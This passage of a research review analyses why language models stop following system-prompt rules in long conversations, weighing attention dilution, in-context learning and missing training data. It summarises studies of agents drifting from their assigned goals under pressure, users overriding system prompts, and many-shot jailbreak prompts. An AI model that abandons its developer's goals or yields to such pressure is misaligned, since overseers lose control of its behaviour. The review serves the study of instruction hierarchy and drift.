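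The following values are invented: $b = 5$, $\delta = 1$, $P = 200$, $m = 2$, $\gamma = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\tau = 0.65$ and $k^* = 5$. At the first turn only $b$ matters, and the model replies in French 99% of the time. At turn 50, after 49 English replies, the log odds are

$$5 - 1.4 - 3.5 - 1.5 = -1.4,$$

which is a 20% chance of French. Now delete two of the three loss terms and enlarge the remaining one until it produces the same 20% by itself. This takes $\delta = 4.5$, $\gamma = 0.92$ or $\tau = 2.8$.

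| Chance of a French reply | Turn 1 | Turn 10 | Turn 26 | Turn 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three terms | 99% | 93% | 62% | 20% |
| dilution only | 99% | 95% | 67% | 20% |
| demonstrations only | 99% | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| missing training only | 99% | 96% | 60% | 20% |

With 100 conversations per point, the sampling error at turn 26 is about 5 percentage points, so an experimenter could hardly tell these curves apart.

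In the model, a well-controlled test of one cause can mislead. If the user pastes 4,600 tokens of figures into the first message, dilution lowers the log odds of a French reply from 5 to 3.6, and the chance of French drops only from 99% to 97%. At turn 50, after 49 English replies, the same reduction of 1.4 lowers the chance from 50% to 20%. An experimenter who tested the filler only in a clean context would conclude that dilution hardly matters. Percentages also overstate the causes' combined effect when each cause is removed separately from the full model. Removing dilution gains 30 points, removing the missing-training term 32, and removing the demonstrations 69. These gains sum to 131 points, although the total loss was only 80. If the additive model is right, the three contributions add up exactly in log odds.

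### What each manipulation should do

The table gives the change in adherence that each explanation predicts by itself. The predictions in the dilution column hold if length alone weakens adherence, with no special competition from particular tokens.

| Manipulation | Attention dilution | In-context learning | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| neutral filler of equal length | falls as far as in ordinary chat | no change | falls if such distances were rare in training |
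| few tokens, many contrary demonstrations | falls slightly | falls steeply | falls beyond the trained number of turns |
| long history of compliant replies | falls | rises | falls beyond the trained lengths |
| instruction repeated at the end | rises | rises, but less after many contrary replies | rises |
| more attention to the instruction | recovers fully | recovers partly | no firm prediction |
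| long training samples instead of matched short ones | little difference | little difference | long samples help more |
| larger model | no firm prediction | demonstrations have more effect | no change if the data is the same |
| trained behaviour with no instruction in the context | no change | falls with contrary demonstrations | falls beyond the trained lengths |

Neutral filler increases $t$ but not $n$, so it should weaken the instruction's priority if dilution is the cause, but not if in-context learning is. The training-data explanation's prediction depends on what the training data lacked. For example, a table of figures in one message puts the rule far from the reply without adding turns, so under this explanation it should weaken the rule's priority only if the training data lacked long distances between rule and reply.

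The opposite test shrinks each exchange to ten tokens, so only 490 tokens follow the system prompt after 49 English replies. Even with a margin of zero, the prompt keeps 29% of the attention, a level that ordinary chat reaches after about five turns. Dilution therefore predicts roughly the adherence of an early turn. In-context learning predicts nearly the full loss of adherence from 49 demonstrations. The loss may be somewhat smaller because Arora and colleagues found in small models that longer examples count for more, and because a reply such as "4" is equally good French and English.

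A long history of compliant replies is the most useful test, since the explanations predict changes in different directions. In-context learning predicts that adherence will rise, because every French reply is evidence for more French. *CAPE* (2025) similarly treats a model's earlier answers to personality questionnaires as demonstrations that make later answers more consistent. Under dilution, a French reply takes up as much attention as an English one of the same length, so adherence should fall. The test needs a rule that the model follows only some of the time, because with the invented values above, 49 French replies would raise the chance of French from 99.3% to 99.6%, a change too small to notice.

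All three explanations predict that repeating the instruction helps, but by different amounts. Under uniform attention, a second copy of the 200-token prompt at turn 50 raises the prompt's share of attention only from 4% to 8%, its level at turn 25. Dilution predicts a full recovery only if attention heads strongly favour recent tokens. Under in-context learning, the repetition adds a fixed amount to the log odds, which enough English replies will outweigh. If training lacked long distances between the rule and the question, the repetition should work very well because it puts the rule right next to the question, as in most training examples. Any text at the end of the context might change the reply, so *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) compares its reminder with neutral text of equal length, but notes that the two still differ in wording and in how much they sound like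 an instruction.

An experimenter can raise attention to the instruction without adding text by adding a constant to the attention scores of its tokens, which widens the margin $m$. If dilution is the whole cause, restoring the instruction's turn-1 share of attention should restore turn-1 adherence. A constant boost should raise the adherence curve but leave it falling, whereas a boost that grows with $\ln t$ should flatten it. Xiang compared the two in multi-turn conversations and found no advantage for the growing boost. If in-context learning is the cause, either boost should help only partly, because the English replies remain in the context. The training-data explanation makes no firm prediction, since it doesn't specify whether the trained habit fails because the rule gets too little attention.

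A retraining test has to compare models trained on long conversations with models trained on short ones about the same subjects. *TurnWise* (2026) cuts the same conversations off after at most one, two, four or eight turns and trains a model on each version. Cutting also removes text, so a strict comparison would add more short conversations until the token counts match. Dilution and in-context learning predict little difference between the resulting models, unless the long conversations happen to teach the model a wider margin or a habit of disregarding its own earlier replies.

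Model size is the weakest test. The softmax formula doesn't include model size, although a larger network has more heads and may reach wider margins. Larger models usually learn more from demonstrations, which should make contrary ones more harmful, but post-training may also give them a higher $b$. *When Context Misleads* (2026) finds that larger models are less resistant to misleading demonstrations. By contrast, *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) finds that larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models go along less with other people's stated beliefs. Both findings could be right, because the first concerns demonstrations and the second concerns stated beliefs.

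The last row concerns trained behaviour, such as refusals, that needs no instruction in the context. A decline in this behaviour would therefore count against dilution as the only cause. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gave models no system prompt, had them talk for up to 15 turns with another model playing the user, and tracked how far their internal state moved from its usual assistant-like region. The movement depended mostly on the latest user message, a result that none of the three explanations predicts. Such a test should therefore end every conversation with the same user message.

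### The shapes of the curves

Dilution makes the attention share fall roughly as $1/t$ once $t$ is much larger than $Pe^m$. In-context learning predicts an S-shaped curve as the number of contrary demonstrations grows. The strict training-data view predicts no change until the conversation is longer than any in training, and then a drop.

An experimenter could compare the three explanations by running one set of conversations with 50 tokens per turn and another with 200. If dilution is the cause, the two adherence curves should match when plotted against total tokens. If demonstrations are the cause, the curves should match when plotted against the number of earlier replies that broke the instruction. If training lacked many-turn conversations, both curves should start to fall at the same turn, even if every earlier reply followed the instruction.

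The shape of a single curve is less informative, because attention share is not the same as adherence. If the odds of a French reply are proportional to the instruction's attention share, adherence falls very slowly, from 99% at 10,000 tokens to about 91% at 100,000 and 50% at a million. But adherence may instead drop sharply once attention falls below a threshold. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) found that one small model kept retrieving a fact almost perfectly until attention to it had fallen by about half, and then failed abruptly. A smooth $1/t$ decline in attention can therefore produce a sudden change in adherence like the one the Bayesian account predicts.

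The formulas also overlap. One of the curves Arora and colleagues fitted to demonstration data is a bounded power law, $C(1+n/n_c)^{-\alpha}+K$. Setting $\alpha = 1$, $C = 1$ and $K = 0$ gives the attention-share formula, but with demonstrations in place of tokens. When every turn adds one reply and about 94 tokens, the two counts rise together, so a good fit to such a curve doesn't favor either explanation.

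Some small-scale experiments show a sharp cutoff. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), models tracked a changing arrangement of objects perfectly up to about their training length, and then their accuracy fell steeply. But a developer can't predict the cutoff from the longest training example alone. Post-training on conversations of mixed length would make the cutoff less sharp, because the number of examples falls gradually as length increases. The cutoff can also move when the data stays the same. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) found in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* that longer training and weight decay, a common training technique, made models worse beyond their training length.

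*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes drift that settles around a stable level. All three explanations allow this, but the level itself is more useful for telling them apart. If dilution is the only cause, the model at worst behaves as if it had no instruction, so adherence can't fall below the rate without one. Contrary demonstrations can push it lower. In VerIFY, Llama 3 70B complied less after 50 turns of disobedience than it did with ordinary replies and no instruction.

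### Changing length and nothing else

Every added token also adds content, so length "never grows alone", as Liu puts it. The usual remedy is to fill the space with irrelevant material. Liu compared filler made of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence with equally long text that resembled the fact the model had to find.

A more drastic remedy is to mask the filler, which hides it from attention but leaves every other token's position number unchanged. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance still drops. Attention dilution can't explain this drop, because masked tokens receive no attention weight and so take none from the instruction. But masking leaves long gaps between the positions of visible tokens, and Liu notes that a model never encounters such gaps in training. The drop may therefore come from the unfamiliar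 positions, which is closer to the training-data explanation.

In conversations, the assistant's replies have to change too. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replays a recorded conversation with the same user messages but replaces every earlier assistant reply with the word "Acknowledged". A second version repeats the word to match the length of each original reply. Comparing the two versions measures the effect of length, and comparing the longer version with the original conversation measures the effect of content. The method needs adapting for the French rule, because "Acknowledged" would itself violate it.

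*Models Recall What They Violate* controls for the number of turns instead, by comparing a user who only writes "Continue." with one who applies increasing pressure. This isolates the effect of pressure, but the model still writes a new proposal at every turn, so demonstrations accumulate in both conditions. Later questions may also be harder than earlier ones. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) found this to be the main reason scores fell in medical conversations. Asking the same probe question after every turn, as in the experiment with two chatbots, avoids that problem.

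### Where the predictions overlap

In-context learning also works through attention, so raising the weight on the rule lowers the weight on the demonstrations. Suppose the French rule gets 4% of a head's attention and the English replies get 60%. If the experimenter boosts the rule to 40%, all the other weights shrink in proportion, and the English replies drop to 37.5%. A successful boost could therefore mean either that the rule had too little weight or that the demonstrations had too much. In agents, Wan and colleagues found that attention to earlier replies grew as attention to the system prompt fell. A cleaner intervention would hold the weight on the English replies fixed and take the extra attention from neutral text.

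The competition version of dilution also depends on content, so it can make the same predictions as in-context learning. Blocking attention to disobedient replies would help whether they compete with the rule or set an example. Text that does only one of these can distinguish the two explanations. If a user mentions that a different chatbot has orders to "answer only in German", that sentence resembles the French rule closely enough to compete with it, but it doesn't show how an assistant behaves. An English reply about the weather sets an example but doesn't resemble a rule.

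Deleting the instruction can also help separate the two. *IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measures a source's influence by removing its text and calculating how much the next-token probabilities change. This avoids relying on attention weights, but the change in probability can shrink even when the instruction's contribution stays the same. Suppose the French rule always adds 4 to the log odds of a French reply. In a neutral context, it raises the chance of French from 50% to 98%. If earlier English replies have lowered the log odds without the rule to $-6$, it raises the chance only from 0.2% to 12%. Under dilution, the contribution itself would shrink, so the comparison with and without the rule should be in log odds.

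Scarce training data can coexist with either mechanism. Training on long samples might widen the attention margin, which would mean that scarcity had caused the dilution, or it might reduce the weight of each English reply. An improvement after retraining doesn't show which happened. The experimenter would have to repeat the filler and demonstration tests on the retrained model and check whether $\delta$, $\gamma$ or $m$ had changed.

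## Whether length or content does the damage

Experimenters have tried to separate the effects of length and content in two kinds of task. Some gave agents a goal in a system prompt and altered the history between the prompt and the agents' later decisions. Others asked models to look up a fact or solve a problem after a long stretch of text. The agent experiments suggest that content does most of the damage. Results from the look-up and problem-solving experiments conflict on whether length alone does any harm.

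### A trading agent with a temporary goal

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its system prompt. Their agent manages stocks at an invented firm, Apex Capital. Each time step is one quarter, in which the agent reads news and growth forecasts, looks up companies' emissions with a tool, and buys or sells. The fast-growing stocks have high emissions, so no purchase serves both profit and the climate.

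In the main version, the system prompt sets a lasting goal, to minimise the portfolio's carbon emissions, but tells the agent to maximise profit first, until the firm manages $5 billion. The agent must check the total itself and then switch goals. The experimenters decide in advance when the total passes $5 billion, so they can vary the temporary phase from 2 to 64 steps, or about 2,900 to 90,800 tokens. They also ensure that the agent ends this phase with over 95% of its portfolio in high-emission stocks. The agent should then pursue low emissions for ten more steps. In some runs it also receives discouraging news articles and e-mails, such as a pension fund's complaint about poor returns. These messages never order the agent to change its goal.

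Arike and colleagues compare each run with a baseline run that has no temporary phase and no pressure:

$$\text{drift through actions} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e), \qquad \text{drift through inaction} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b).$$

Here $\phi$ is the fraction of the available budget that the agent invests in low-emission stocks, and $\psi$ is the fraction of its final portfolio still in high-emission stocks. The subscripts $e$ and $b$ stand for the evaluated run and the baseline. If the baseline agent invests 80% of its budget in low-emission stocks and the evaluated agent invests 60%, the drift through actions is 0.2. An agent that buys the low-emission stocks it should but never sells its high-emission ones drifts only through inaction.

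Drift grew with the length of the temporary phase, but the amount varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift through actions in 240 runs, and drifted only slightly through inaction in the hardest conditions. All four models hardly drifted over 30 steps when they faced pressure but had no temporary phase and a prompt that stressed the goal. Arike and colleagues suggest that an agent in this position can repeat its earlier, correct choices, whereas an agent leaving a temporary phase has to stop doing what it did during that phase.

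### Repeated tokens and noise replies

Each step of the temporary phase adds about 1,400 tokens and one more example of profit-seeking. To separate the effect of length from that of the examples, Arike and colleagues replaced the phase with one user message that repeated a single token to match the original history's length, up to about 39,000 tokens. They kept the pressure in the last ten steps. At the maximum length, the system prompt of roughly 400 tokens would receive only about 1% of the attention if attention were uniform. Yet the agents drifted much less than they did with the original history, and their drift increased only slightly as the message got longer. The exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku's drift through inaction.

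This is close to the neutral-filler test, and the result counts against length as the main cause. The replacement removed both the profit-seeking examples and the many separate turns, so the result doesn't show what in the original history mattered. A defender of the training-data explanation could still say that the model lacked practice with many turns.

In another ablation, Arike and colleagues kept the user messages but replaced every reply, tool call and tool result with a sentence of random strings. Drift rose with the number of noise replies, and they conclude that agents match the patterns in their context. But the noise replies contain no profit-seeking. An agent that imitates them writes gibberish, calls no tool and buys nothing, which earns it the maximum drift score. The experiment therefore supports the view that agents copy the form of their earlier replies, but doesn't show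 that they adopt the goal behind them.

The statistics are weak too. For each model, Arike and colleagues correlated the drift scores in each ablation with the original scores across five phase lengths. The correlations ran from 0.16 to 0.89 with noise replies and from −0.48 to 0.77 with the repeated token. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the one for GPT-4o's inaction score with noise replies does. Any two curves that rise with length will also correlate to some degree. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

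Another control emptied the agent's context after the temporary phase but left its portfolio intact. Drift then no longer rose with the length of the phase, so the rise had come from the text in its context rather than from a more complicated portfolio.

The simulation is unusual as evidence about instruction priority because the system prompt itself orders the agent to seek profit in the temporary phase. An agent that keeps seeking profit for too long has failed to switch from one part of its instructions to another, with some encouragement from the e-mails, but it hasn't obeyed a user over a developer. The four models also date from July to November 2024.

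### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, this time with profit as the lasting goal. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed practically no drift over 30 steps of pressure. In another test, GPT-4o mini, which does drift, played the first 30 steps before a newer model took over. Qwen3 and Gemini without reasoning continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to that goal. When the newer models took over after GPT-4o mini had played a 32-step temporary phase and the next ten steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within ten steps.

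These results come close to a test at constant length. Qwen3 keeps to its goal after 30 steps of its own obedient trading but not after 30 steps of another agent's disobedient trading. VerIFY found the same kind of gap between obedient and disobedient histories. The Qwen3 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of content, though, because Qwen3 also inherits the other agent's portfolio, which is full of the wrong stocks. The drift score counts existing holdings, so an agent that invests all its new money correctly but sells nothing still appears to drift. Several models did this after the 32-step phase.

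The effect also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first, most of the newer models recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift, and only Qwen3 still drifted notably after the pressure runs. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is less likely to confuse a model than managing a portfolio. Most models drifted more after 32 trading steps than after 16, but doubling the steps doubles both the tokens and the examples, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of content.

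### Worse answers from evidence the model can recite

Problem-solving tests give more support to length as the cause. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues split each problem into evidence and a question, put the evidence at the start and the question at the end, and filled the space between them with essays. The problems were grade-school maths (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), short programming tasks (HumanEval), and sums of three variables from a list of 50.

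In a separate test, the models had to recite the evidence and the question word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited both without an error for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, as well as it did with the short versions. But its accuracy in answering the questions fell by 24.2%. Across models and tasks, the losses ranged from 13.9% to 85%.

Filler essays may distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with whitespace. They then masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it at all. The table shows how many percentage points Llama lost with 30,000 tokens of filler in each condition.

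| Task | Whitespace | Masked filler |
|---|---|---|
| sums of variables | 48 | 50 |
| grade-school maths | 7 | 19.6 |
| programming | 19.4 | 50 |

Whitespace generally hurt the larger commercial models less, but the results varied. GPT-4o lost 7 points on the maths and 1 on the exam questions. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the maths, while the Claude model in the test lost 67.6 on the exam questions.

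Du and colleagues also moved the whitespace in front of the evidence, so that the evidence and the question stayed together. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral 7B. A lack of practice with long distances between evidence and question can't explain this loss, but attention dilution can, because the whitespace is visible to the model and takes some of the attention.

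Dilution can't explain the losses from masked filler, but a pure length effect doesn't explain the table well either. If filler did harm only by making the text longer, masked filler should cause no larger losses than visible blank space. On maths and programming, masked filler caused losses more than twice as large.

### Neutral filler and rival statements

Liu used a simpler task and got a very different result. The context contains one fact, "The secret code of the river is 4821", and ends by asking for the river's code. Liu kept the total length and the fact's position fixed and filled the rest of the context with either neutral text, such as random numbers, or statements of the same form as the fact, each pairing a noun from a list of 51 with its own code. The accuracies below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

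| Surrounding text | Length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| neutral, visible | 32,000 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| the same text, masked | 32,000 | 0.48 to 0.54 |
| statements of the same form | 8,000 to 32,000 | 0.11 to 0.21 |

Neutral filler therefore did almost no damage, even at 32,000 tokens. Three of the other four models had similar results up to 4,000 tokens, while OLMo 2 1B dropped to 0.91 at about 2,000.

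Nearly all the damage came from statements that gave the river a different code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models' accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 without any such conflicting statement and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. Statements about other nouns hardly mattered. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, one conflicting statement cut the probability of the right code to about 25% of its value in a short context, two cut it to 11%, and six or more to 3%. An even split of probability among the codes stated for the river would have given 50%, 33% and at most 14%.

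However, when the text contains more than one code for the river, the task gives the model no way to know which is right. At 32,000 tokens, the text contains about 50 other codes on average, so a random choice would be right about 2% of the time. In a conversation with a system prompt, the trained ranking is supposed to settle such conflicts. Liu's result shows how strongly contradictory text interferes when nothing ranks it, but it doesn't show how much a ranking would help.

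Liu also measured how much attention the final token paid to the fact, in the eight heads that attended to it most in a short context. Over 126,473 trials, the logarithm of that attention explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss of probability, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. Length varied only from 512 to 2,048 tokens in this analysis, which limited how much it could explain, but the gap persisted between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, where attention explained 32% and length 2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

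This fits the competition version of the dilution explanation much better than the sheer-length version. It isn't causal evidence, because Liu didn't change any attention weights, and a model that is already reading a rival's code will attend less to the right code. In contexts without a rival, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance, so attention mostly reflects whether a rival was there.

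Results on larger models partly agree. *MUDDLE* (2026) added documents to a source text and found that random ones barely lowered GPT-5-mini's performance, while equally long documents on the same topic lowered it somewhat more. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports that the harm from an irrelevant passage stops growing at about 50 tokens. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy stayed between 38% and 44% from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 71% to 60%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Neither result rules out harm from the first 200,000 tokens.

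*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) complicates Liu's conclusion. Gao and colleagues shortened contexts from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens while keeping hard distractors, passages likely to mislead the model, at 20%, 50% or 80% of the material. Accuracy improved as the contexts shrank, and at any given length it was mostly similar for all three percentages. Shortening a context at a fixed percentage also removes distractors, so length and the number of distractors still changed together. But raising the percentage from 20% to 80% multiplies the number of hard distractors by 4, and lengthening the context from 27,000 to 131,000 tokens multiplies it by 4.9. If only that number mattered, the first change should do almost as much harm as the second, yet it made little difference. Gao and colleagues conclude that the first few hard distractors do the most harm and that length matters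 more after that. Neutral filler may therefore be harmless only when the context contains no hard distractors.

### What masking tests

Liu reproduced the masking result. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 to 18 points on exam questions. Du and colleagues reason that masking removes every distraction, so the remaining loss must come from length. Liu instead attributes it to the gap that masking leaves in the position numbers. Suppose the evidence takes up positions 1 to 50 and the question starts at position 30,051. The model can attend to nothing between them, but the numbering still puts them 30,000 tokens apart. In training, tokens that far apart always had visible text between them.

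The comparison with visible filler favours Liu, at least for retrieval. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 46 points when random numbers were masked and none when the same numbers were visible. The question is still open for reasoning, because Liu has no visible-filler results on exam questions beyond 4,096 tokens, and some of the loss at 30,000 tokens could still be due to length. On exam questions at 4,096 tokens, the model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with that text masked and 36.0% with whitespace. Whitespace lowered the score by far the most, although Du and colleagues chose it as the least distracting filler.

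Liu's reading seems to support the training-data explanation, and Du and colleagues also link their result to a position bias that models learn in training. This support is only general, though, because ordinary conversations have no gaps in their position numbering. If models failed merely because the evidence was unusually far away, visible filler should hurt as much as masked filler, but in retrieval it doesn't.

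Defenders of the explanation can reasonably reply that models get far more practice at retrieving distant text than at obeying distant instructions, so visible filler could weaken instruction priority without harming retrieval.

Three versions of the French conversation could test this, with the 4,000-token table of figures visible, masked or deleted. If only the masked version weakens the rule, the cause is the gap in the position numbering. If only the visible version does, the figures must be taking attention from the rule or interfering in some other way. If both weaken it equally, the likely cause is distance.

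### From looking up facts to following rules

Filler may do more harm to a rule than to a fact. Liu's question repeats the words "secret code of the river", so it matches the evidence almost perfectly, and the margin in the attention-share formula is large. A question about what to do in London shares no words with "answer only in French", so the rule may have a much smaller margin and lose its influence sooner.

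A rule also has to hold for a whole reply. Suppose filler lowers the chance of a correct token from 100% to 99.9%. A five-token code would still be correct 99.5% of the time, but only 82% of 200-token replies would stay free of English. So a retrieval test could miss a weakening that a test of rule-following would detect.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) tested instruction priority directly by putting a rule in the system prompt, inserting up to eight harmless turns from a chat dataset, and ending with a user message that contradicted the rule. Violations generally increased with the number of turns in all three models, especially for rules about format. In a separate test of Gemma 4 31B, the system prompt said to respond only in English and the last message asked for the previous response in French. The model followed the system prompt 61.7% of the time with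 one inserted turn and 0.0% with eight.

A decline that steep over eight turns is hard to attribute to demonstrations of the wrong language. The inserted replies were presumably in English, as the rule required, so under a simple in-context-learning account, compliance should have risen. But in each reply the assistant also did what the user asked, and eight such examples could teach the model to do what the user asks next, including switching to French. Dilution would also explain the decline, since every inserted turn adds tokens. Kariyappa and Suh did not test a version with neutral filler of the same length, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

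Other conversation experiments provide evidence about content. In *IHDec*, Liu and colleagues tested models on IHEval, a benchmark of the instruction hierarchy. Adherence fell most in multi-turn conversations where the user contradicted the system prompt twice, and they link this to a history that reinforces the format the user wants. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". On a scale from 0 to 1, this raised the final score by 0.069 with short replacements and by 0.068 with replacements as long as the original replies. Most of the harm therefore came from the content of the old replies, not their length.

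That average covers 264 conversations, and the effect varied widely between tasks. In the full set of 2,973 conversations, the short replacements raised scores by 0.223 when the model had to call functions and lowered them by 0.133 when it had to write code, perhaps because the model's earlier drafts were useful. None of the tasks had a system prompt that conflicted with a user, so the results are evidence about how a history affects performance but, like retrieval tests, don't directly test instruction priority.

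Even drift in agents is an unreliable measure of how well they prioritize instructions. Menon and colleagues followed the system prompt directly with a user message ordering the opposite goal. Qwen3 kept to the system prompt more often than any other model outside the GPT-5 family, though it was among the models that most readily inherited drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly obeyed the user, yet it resisted drift better than Qwen3 in several other tests. Ranking two explicit orders and keeping a goal through a misleading history seem to be partly separate abilities, so an experiment on one may not explain why the other weakens.

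The evidence is mixed for trained behaviour that needs no instruction in the context. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, separated length from content in many-shot prompts and concluded that context length mattered more than the number or content of the examples. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded agents' tasks with 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of text and found that in longer contexts some models refused unsafe requests more often and others less often. The type and position of the padding affected how well the agents performed.

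A fading system prompt doesn't readily explain changes in both directions, and neither do harmful demonstrations, since most of the padding contained none. The training-data explanation fits these changes better, because a model without practice at 200,000 tokens could become more or less cautious at that length. But an agent that has lost track of its task may also refuse, or fail to refuse, for reasons that have little to do with safety training.

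## Whether the instruction is lost or outweighed

When a model writes English at turn 50 despite a rule to answer only in French, the rule may have stopped affecting the reply, or it may still affect the reply but be outweighed by something else. Attention dilution implies that the rule has lost its effect, while in-context learning implies that the earlier English replies outweigh it. Missing training could cause either failure.

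Suppose that at turn 1 the rule adds 6 to the log odds of a French reply and the rest of the context subtracts 1. The total is 5, which makes French 99% likely. By turn 50 the total is −1, and French is 27% likely. Adherence would fall by the same amount if the rule now added 0 and the rest of the context still subtracted 1, or if the rule still added 6 and the rest now subtracted 7.

Restoring the rule's original share of attention should distinguish the two cases, because it would return the probability of French to 99% if the rule had faded but leave it unchanged if the rule was outweighed. The boost must not go beyond that original share. If it adds an extra 3 to the log odds of French when the rule is outweighed, the probability rises from 27% to 88%, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the rule had faded.

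Experimenters can also ask the model whether the user's message conflicts with its instructions. If the instruction was outweighed, the model should be able to answer correctly, but it might also answer correctly if it retrieves the instruction only when asked about it.

### Cancelling the dilution

Xiang, whose theorem concerns the fading of a prompt's imprint on the network's internal state, also tried to stop the fading. In a context of $n$ tokens with a prompt of $P$ tokens, the intervention adds

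$$s \ln\frac{n}{P}$$

to the attention score of every prompt token except the first, which often serves as an attention sink. This multiplies each prompt token's weight, relative to the later text, by $(n/P)^s$. If attention is otherwise uniform, a boost with $s = 1$ gives the 200-token French prompt about 53% of the attention in a context of 2,000 tokens and 50% in one of 20,000, instead of 10% and 1%. Xiang also tried a version with a separate strength for each attention head, fitted so that the head's attention to a typical prompt token stopped declining.

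The table gives the decay exponent in the last layer of Pythia-160m, where 0 means that the imprint doesn't fade.

| Stage of training | No boost | Same boost for all heads ($s=1$) | Boost fitted to each head |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| about 1 billion tokens | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| fully trained | 0.65 | 0.25 | −0.01 |

In the fully trained network, a prompt's imprint normally falls to 22% of its original strength when the prompt is ten times as far away. Applying the same boost to all heads preserves 56% of the imprint, and the fitted boost preserves all of it.

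As a control, Xiang gave an equally strong boost to a stretch of text just after the prompt. This lowered the last layer's exponent only from 0.65 to 0.53. In layer 6, it lowered the exponent from 0.56 to 0.34, about half the effect of boosting the prompt itself, which lowered it to 0.11. According to Xiang, the tokens right after the prompt already carry some of its influence, so attention to them preserves that influence too.

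The boost also made the model worse at predicting text. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts, rose by 2.6% at $s = 0.5$ and by 16.1% at $s = 1$, compared with 10.3% for the placebo at $s = 1$. Part of this increase probably arose because the prompts were unrelated to the Wikipedia passages that followed. In a small preliminary run where the model had written the later text from the prompt, a full boost raised perplexity by only 8.3%. The boost fitted to each head raised perplexity by at least 140%, so the network was then operating far outside the conditions it was trained for.

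Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the forgetting, since the forgetting disappears when the boost compensates for dilution. This conclusion is too strong for a trained network, because the fitted boost cancels any decline in a head's attention to the prompt, whatever the cause. It would work equally well if the head had learned to favour more relevant text. The boost that offsets only the growing number of tokens left an exponent of 0.25. The experiment does show that the imprint depends on attention to the prompt and that more attention can preserve it. But a network can register a rule and still follow something else, so preserving the imprint does not guarantee obedience.

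### Extra attention for the French rule

Pythia-160m had no post-training and no instruction to obey, so Xiang also tested two small chat models with the system prompt "answer only in French". When Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct wrote single replies of 2,048 tokens, 31% were entirely in French. A boost with $s = 0.5$ raised the share to 94%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost.

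Dilution explains this better than in-context learning does. Until a reply's first lapse, everything the model has written is in French, so its own text demonstrates the rule. But Xiang forced the models to keep writing to a fixed length, and much of the late text was filler written after the story had ended. As a side effect, the boost raised the share of the 1.5B model's replies that discussed the instruction itself in their second half from 19% to between 56% and 69%.

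Xiang avoided the forced length in an eight-turn test, where the user kept asking the 1.5B model in English for the next chapter of a story. Each condition had 32 conversations. One type of boost grew with the logarithm of the context length, while the other stayed constant at the same average strength.

| Boost | French share of late replies | Conversations entirely in French |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.81 to 0.87 | 25 of 32 |
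| growing, strength 0.1 | 0.90 | 27 of 32 |
| constant, same average | 0.94 | 27 of 32 |
| growing, strength 0.25 | 0.96 | 29 of 32 |
| constant, same average | 0.94 | 28 of 32 |

Late replies come from the last three turns, except in the no-boost row, which covers every turn after the first. Xiang calls the differences trends, and the largest gain in the last column is only four conversations. Constant boosts did about as well as growing ones, although under the dilution explanation, only a growing boost should keep adherence from falling.

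This is weak evidence against dilution, because the two types of boost were similar. If a conversation grows eightfold, a growing boost of strength 0.25 increases by only $0.25 \ln 8 \approx 0.5$. Without a boost, the French share also fell only slightly, from 0.90 in the first turn, so there was little decline to prevent. With the stronger growing boost, the late replies were more French than the unboosted first reply, so the boost had strengthened the rule beyond its starting level. That should help whether the rule had faded or was outweighed.

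### Split-softmax and repeated prompts

Li and colleagues, who ran the experiment with two chatbots, tried to reduce the drift with a method called split-softmax. It computes the attention weights as usual, adds up the system prompt's share $\pi$, and replaces that share with

$$\pi' = \pi^k, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1.$$

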